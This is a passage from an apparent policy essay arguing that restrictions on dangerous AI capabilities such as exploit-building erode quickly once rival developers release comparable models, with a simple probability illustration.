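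The two kinds of limit also fail differently. The Pentagon worked around Anthropic's refusal by spending seven months moving to other suppliers. A restriction on a dangerous capability stops working for everyone as soon as one capable developer releases a similar model without effective safeguards. Suppose each rival has an independent 10% chance of doing so in any month. The restriction then has a 53% chance of lasting six months if there is one rival, and an 8% chance if there are four.

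Anthropic put a Mythos-class model with safeguards on general sale after nine weeks, so the remaining restriction mainly covered the model's most dangerous skills. That restriction may not last long if the unnamed developer cited by the House committees is right that Z.ai's newest model already matches Mythos Preview at building exploits. If attackers can download a model that good, withholding Mythos Preview from a hospital or a water company no longer protects anyone and leaves defenders with worse tools than attackers.
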